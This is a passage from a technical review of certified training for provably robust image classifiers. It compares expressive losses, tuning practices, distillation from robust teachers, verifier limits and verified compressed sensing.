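The result at 2/255 is fairly convincing because the best networks had trained on losses above the branch-and-bound loss, and so above the true worst-case loss. At 8/255, the best networks had trained on losses below the branch-and-bound loss. The true worst-case loss may also be below the branch-and-bound loss, so those training losses could have been closer to the true loss than measured. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, both criteria gave the same α.

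At 2/255 the closest approximations always had higher standard accuracy, and the sum of the two accuracies was only 0.3 to 1.5 points lower, so someone who cares mostly about accuracy on unmodified images might prefer them.

### Does the formula matter?

De Palma and colleagues argue that a loss's expressivity matters more than its formula. Their best evidence comes from tuning SABR, an older loss, themselves. Müller and colleagues had reported 28.85% standard and 20.46% certified accuracy for it on TinyImageNet. By reducing α from 0.4 to 0.01 and penalizing large weights more strongly, De Palma and colleagues raised these figures to 38.68% and 25.85%, close to the results of the three new losses. SABR could therefore already achieve most of the improvement on TinyImageNet.

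The same formula can also give very different results. In 2021, Jiameng Fan and Wenchao Li used a loss equivalent to MTL-IBP, with α = 0.5, as a baseline in a training procedure similar to COLT's. IBP could certify 26.22% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 for their network. De Palma and colleagues reached about 34.6% with the same α, an improvement they attribute to simpler training and better initialisation. The three formulas in the table differ by only 0.4 points of certified accuracy at 8/255, less than the 0.6 points between the best and worst of several CC-IBP runs.

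This evidence supports the view that expressive losses are roughly interchangeable, but not that a good loss has to be expressive. A more direct test of the second claim replaces the attacked image with the unmodified one, so that α = 0 gives the ordinary loss instead of the adversarial loss. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, this cut CC-IBP's certified accuracy from 63.78% to 38.80%, even with a higher α. At 8/255, certified accuracy fell by only two points, and standard accuracy rose by four. Including the adversarial loss in the range therefore seems essential at the small radius but much less important at the large one.

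The losses used for the headline CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 also may not meet the definition of expressivity. The proof that they do assumes that the attacked image lies inside the region IBP bounds. For these results, the attack searched up to 4.2/255 while IBP used the target radius of 2/255, so the image could lie outside that region.

### Tuning on the test images

De Palma and colleagues chose the settings for the table's three new losses by checking results on the evaluation images. They disclose this and explain that they followed common practice to make the comparison fair. But this practice inflates results, because some settings do well on those particular images by luck.

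Choosing α on held-out images instead of the test images lowered CC-IBP's standard and certified accuracy at 2/255 by only about 0.1 points each. This probably understates the effect of tuning on the test images, because the other settings still came from the original tuning.

Another problem is that researchers usually tune their own method carefully but compare it with published figures for older ones. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) put the main methods into one codebase, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation (layers that rescale values using averages over a batch of images), and tuned every method again. Most methods improved. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.28% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.41%, a gap of 0.13 points, down from about half a point in the literature. MTL-IBP still had much higher standard accuracy, at 54.28% against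 48.51%. At 2/255 it also kept a large lead in certified accuracy, at 64.41% against 55.99%.

Mao and colleagues also found MTL-IBP well ahead on TinyImageNet, with 27.73% certified accuracy against 22.31% for STAPS and 20.96% for SABR. The SABR figure is probably too low, because Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published box sizes and tried only larger ones, while De Palma and colleagues had got a much better SABR result with a far smaller box.

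In the 2026 paper on distillation from robust teachers, De Palma cites CTBench as evidence that expressive losses remain the state of the art, but calls their standard accuracy "still far from ideal".

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) object to comparing methods by a single pair of accuracies, because the result depends on which trade-off the researchers tuned for. They look instead for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network from the same method beats on both accuracies. They did 300 automated training runs for each method on each benchmark, then used α,β-CROWN to verify the most promising networks.

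Older methods again performed better than their reputation suggested. CROWN-IBP, which trains on a mixture of CROWN and IBP bounds, reached 76.33% standard and 60.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in CTBench. MTL-IBP was still better on both, with 79.87% and 64.54%. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reached 39.75% standard and 30.67% certified accuracy, while one of the SABR networks reached 42.10% and 27.42%. SABR generally had higher standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP had higher certified accuracy.

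At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front. One IBP network reached 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, close to the 54.18% and 35.27% of an MTL-IBP network. IBP improved partly because Kaulen and colleagues gave the ordinary loss some weight, as IBP's inventors had done, a practice later researchers dropped. The resulting loss is also an adjustable mixture, but it doesn't use an attack, so it is not expressive in De Palma's sense. At this radius, being able to adjust the mixture may matter more than having the adversarial loss at one end.

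The study also compared De Palma's three formulas on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP performed about equally well, and Exp-IBP was slightly worse. At 8/255, MTL-IBP was slightly ahead of the other two. The choice of formula has a small effect even after thorough tuning.

Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test images in their main comparison, but they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that published results, including those tuned on the test set in CTBench and in De Palma's work, substantially overestimate how well these networks perform on new images.

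## What does provable robustness cost, and how far does it reach?

A network trained to be provably robust loses accuracy on ordinary images, and the proofs cover only small changes to pixel values. De Palma acknowledges both limits. In the paper on expressive losses, De Palma and colleagues use ImageNet to show the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. The best network they cite classified 57.70% of images correctly under attack at a radius of 4/255, while the best earlier certified accuracy was 9.54%, on downscaled images and at a radius of 1/255. De Palma's 2026 result at 1/255 is about 14%.

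### The loss of accuracy

In his sole-authored 2026 paper, De Palma compares pairs of networks with the same seven-layer architecture. In each pair, the teacher is trained adversarially with a ten-step attack, and the student is trained with CC-Dist, his certified training method. He measures their empirical robustness on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
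|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Student, 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Student, 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, with verification limited to 600 seconds per image. The teacher's 1.2% is therefore low more because images were left undecided than because attacks succeeded.

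The student's standard accuracy is 6.7 points lower than the teacher's at 2/255 and 23 points lower at 8/255. Its accuracy under attack falls by much less, 2.6 and 4.8 points. The drop in standard accuracy is larger when measured against ordinary training, because adversarial training also lowers it. De Palma picked each teacher for the student it produced, so other adversarially trained networks may be more accurate than these teachers.

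Proofs also take a lot of computation. On a single GPU, verification took less than eight hours for a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and about twelve days for an ImageNet64 network. De Palma notes that branch and bound is too slow to check each new input in a real-time system.

### Learning from a robust teacher

De Palma argues that adversarial training learns a more useful representation of images than certified training does. CC-Dist is meant to transfer some of that representation through knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The student learns to match the teacher's features, which are the numbers that enter the last layer, while the CC-IBP loss keeps the student's robustness provable.

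For one feature, write t for the teacher's value on the unmodified image and h for the student's value on the attacked image. IBP gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the student's value over the whole region. CC-Dist mixes these with the α from CC-IBP:

L = (1 − α)·h + α·l,

U = (1 − α)·h + α·u.

The distillation term R takes the larger of (L − t)² and (U − t)² for each feature and adds up the results. The full loss is

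CC-Dist = CC-IBP + β·R,

where β is 5 divided by the number of features.

Suppose a feature's value is 1 in the teacher and 0.8 in the student, and IBP's limits are 0 and 3. At α = 0.01, which De Palma uses for 2/255, L is 0.792 and U is 0.822. The feature adds 0.043 to R, nearly all of it because the student differs from the teacher. At α = 0.5, his value for 8/255, L is 0.4 and U is 1.9. The feature adds 0.81, mostly because IBP's range is wide, so training puts more weight on narrowing that range.

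De Palma trained six networks with each method on each benchmark. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist raised average standard accuracy from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, standard accuracy rose from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255 only standard accuracy clearly improved, from 54.13% to 55.18%.

On ImageNet64, standard accuracy rose from 26.41% to 28.62% and certified accuracy from 13.56% to 14.12%. The CC-IBP baseline was already far better than in the earlier paper, after De Palma reduced α from 0.05 to 0.005 and widened the second-to-last layer. This supports the earlier suspicion that a lower α would help.

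A teacher with almost no certified accuracy can thus help train a student with high certified accuracy. The teacher does have to be robust in practice, since teachers trained without attacks gave worse results. De Palma again tuned on the evaluation images. He also used them to choose the teacher, which may have slightly favoured CC-Dist, since CC-IBP has no teacher.

### A possible ceiling for ReLU networks

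Distillation also helped SABR and MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but neither improved significantly on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In that setting, SortNet still has a higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist, 40.39% against 35.52%, with nearly the same standard accuracy. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks "may have fundamental limitations in this regime".

The evidence for this is indirect. All the leading ReLU networks in the comparison were trained on loose bounds, so the limit could come from the training method. The 8/255 teacher is a ReLU network, and it classifies 41.62% of images correctly under AutoAttack. If it is truly robust on most of those images, ReLU networks can be about as robust as SortNet, and the difficulty is in proving it. De Palma proposes trying distillation on networks like SortNet.

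### Images that remain undecided

The 2026 verification competition included a set of problems that shows the limits of current verifiers. Konstantin Kaulen contributed the set, and Ladner and colleagues describe it. The set uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP: a seven-layer network and a wider version of it for each of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and TinyImageNet at 1/255.

Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%. Nearly half of the timeouts came from the wide network for 2/255, which has 60.28% certified accuracy and 14.33% undecided images, compared with 66.04% and 6.58% for the narrower network. The wide network may still be more robust, because its true robustness could be as high as 74.61%, while the narrower network's is at most 72.62%.

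At 8/255, only about 1.3% of images were undecided. The narrower network has 35.49% certified accuracy at this radius, and a perfect verifier could raise it to at most 36.83%. Better verifiers could therefore meaningfully improve certified accuracy for these networks at the small radius, but at 8/255 any substantial improvement has to come from training.

For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 problems, ten per network. Three of each ten had timed out in the first run and three more had taken over 100 seconds, so the set is much harder than a random sample. α,β-CROWN did best, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, which left 22 problems unsolved. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. Competition rules cap the total time for a set at six hours, an average of six minutes per problem, so a longer run might solve some of the 22. The simple entry that tries one attack and then CROWN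 also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs, so the main difficulty for the stronger tools was proving robustness.

### Certified training as a defence against attacks

In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tested whether certified training helps networks resist attacks when no proof of robustness is needed. They focused on catastrophic overfitting, which can occur when adversarial training uses a single-step attack because multi-step attacks are too slow. The network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step one.

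It tends to happen when the network's behaviour is far from linear near the training images, so that one step in the steepest direction no longer leads to a bad image. De Palma and colleagues reasoned that tighter IBP bounds might prevent this. They added IBP to single-step training through the expressive losses, and also designed ForwAbs, a penalty that takes one pass through a network, while IBP takes about two. ForwAbs starts with the width of the allowed pixel range, 2ε, and multiplies it through the layers using the absolute values of the weights. It ignores the ReLUs, so its widths are at least as large as IBP's. The training loss includes the sum of the final widths.

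In tests on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, Exp-IBP, MTL-IBP and ForwAbs all prevented catastrophic overfitting at radii up to 24/255. At 24/255, networks trained with these methods also resisted AutoAttack better than networks trained with a five-step attack, and took less time to train. But the researchers had tuned the methods for that radius, and the methods lost much of their robustness at 12/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, MTL-IBP itself caused catastrophic overfitting.

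The next experiment used the seven-layer network and a longer training schedule. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with five and ten attack steps, and N-FGSM is a single-step method that adds random noise. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs generate their attacks with N-FGSM, while IBP uses no attack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
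|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, plain IBP beats PGD-10, and IBP can prove 16.56% of the images robust, nearly all of those that survive AutoAttack. At 16/255 its lead is within the variation between runs, and at 8/255 it is far behind. But every method scores low at 24/255. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that always predicted the same class would score 10% under any attack.

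On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the multi-step methods were clearly better. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, and conclude that current certified training has "severe limitations" on harder datasets. Depth also makes the IBP loss hard to control. Before training, the loss of the 18-layer network was more than ten billion times that of the shallower ones. Certified training therefore seems most useful as a defence when the perturbations are large, the network is fairly shallow and the task is easy.

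### Other changes and other data

De Palma warns in the 2026 paper that high certified accuracy for small pixel changes does not generally guarantee robustness to other kinds of change, or to the same small changes in images from very different conditions. All the benchmarks are image datasets, and he expects other kinds of data, such as language, to bring their own difficulties. The ethics statement in the paper on expressive losses also says that good results on the tested benchmarks don't guarantee success elsewhere.

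Some evidence suggests that the benefits extend beyond what the proofs cover. Mao and colleagues found that certified networks generalise well to images with certain kinds of corruption. They measured this on particular images, so it is not guaranteed for others.

A pixel-by-pixel limit misses many ordinary changes to an image. For example, rotating a picture slightly can change a pixel at the edge of an object from black to white, a change of 255/255. De Palma has co-authored work on verifying robustness to such geometric changes.

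A simple way to verify robustness to a geometric change is to find the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the change, then have the verifier check every image within those limits. One problem set in the 2026 competition does this for a camera moving through a room. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Larger movements would widen the pixel limits and admit more images that no camera could take.

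Robustness is not always desirable. De Palma and colleagues point out that people can use adversarial examples against unethical machine learning systems, and that provable robustness would protect those systems too. In the 2026 paper, De Palma suggests targeted regulation as one possible response.

### Proving that a network is always right

Even a perfect robustness proof verifies only a partial specification, because it doesn't cover what the network does on other inputs. For most tasks, nobody can write down the correct answer for every possible input. *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024), which De Palma co-authored, addresses a mathematical task for which this is possible.

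Compressed sensing recovers a list of n numbers, most of them zero, from fewer than n measurements, each a weighted sum of the numbers. The network only has to find which entries are non-zero, since ordinary linear algebra can then recover their values. It gives one output per entry, which should be positive if the entry is non-zero and negative if it is zero. To prove the network correct, a verifier has to show that every output has the right sign for every allowed list.

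Here an allowed list has exactly k non-zero entries, each between a fixed minimum and 1. With 50 entries and k = 5, there are more than two million ways to place the non-zero entries, and checking each separately would take too long. Bunel and colleagues adapted a bounding method like CROWN, which only requires finding the minimum of a linear function over all allowed lists. They compute the least each entry could contribute if non-zero, then add up the k smallest contributions. With coefficients 2, −1, 0.5 and −3, a minimum value of 0.1 and k = 2, the contributions are 0.2, −1, 0.05 and −3. The two smallest are −3 and −1, so the minimum of the function is −4.

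They trained the network on the hardest lists they could find and added the penalty from IBP-R to make the network easier to verify. In some experiments they also trained the measurement weights, which allowed a stronger penalty. They obtained provably correct networks for lists of up to 50 numbers. The method also worked when some measurements recorded only whether a sum exceeded a threshold, where traditional algorithms have no known guarantee.

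These proofs cover every input the task allows, which no robustness certificate for an image classifier does. They assume exact measurements and a known number of non-zero entries, and the problems are small. Image classification has no comparable definition of a correct answer, so this approach cannot be applied to it directly.
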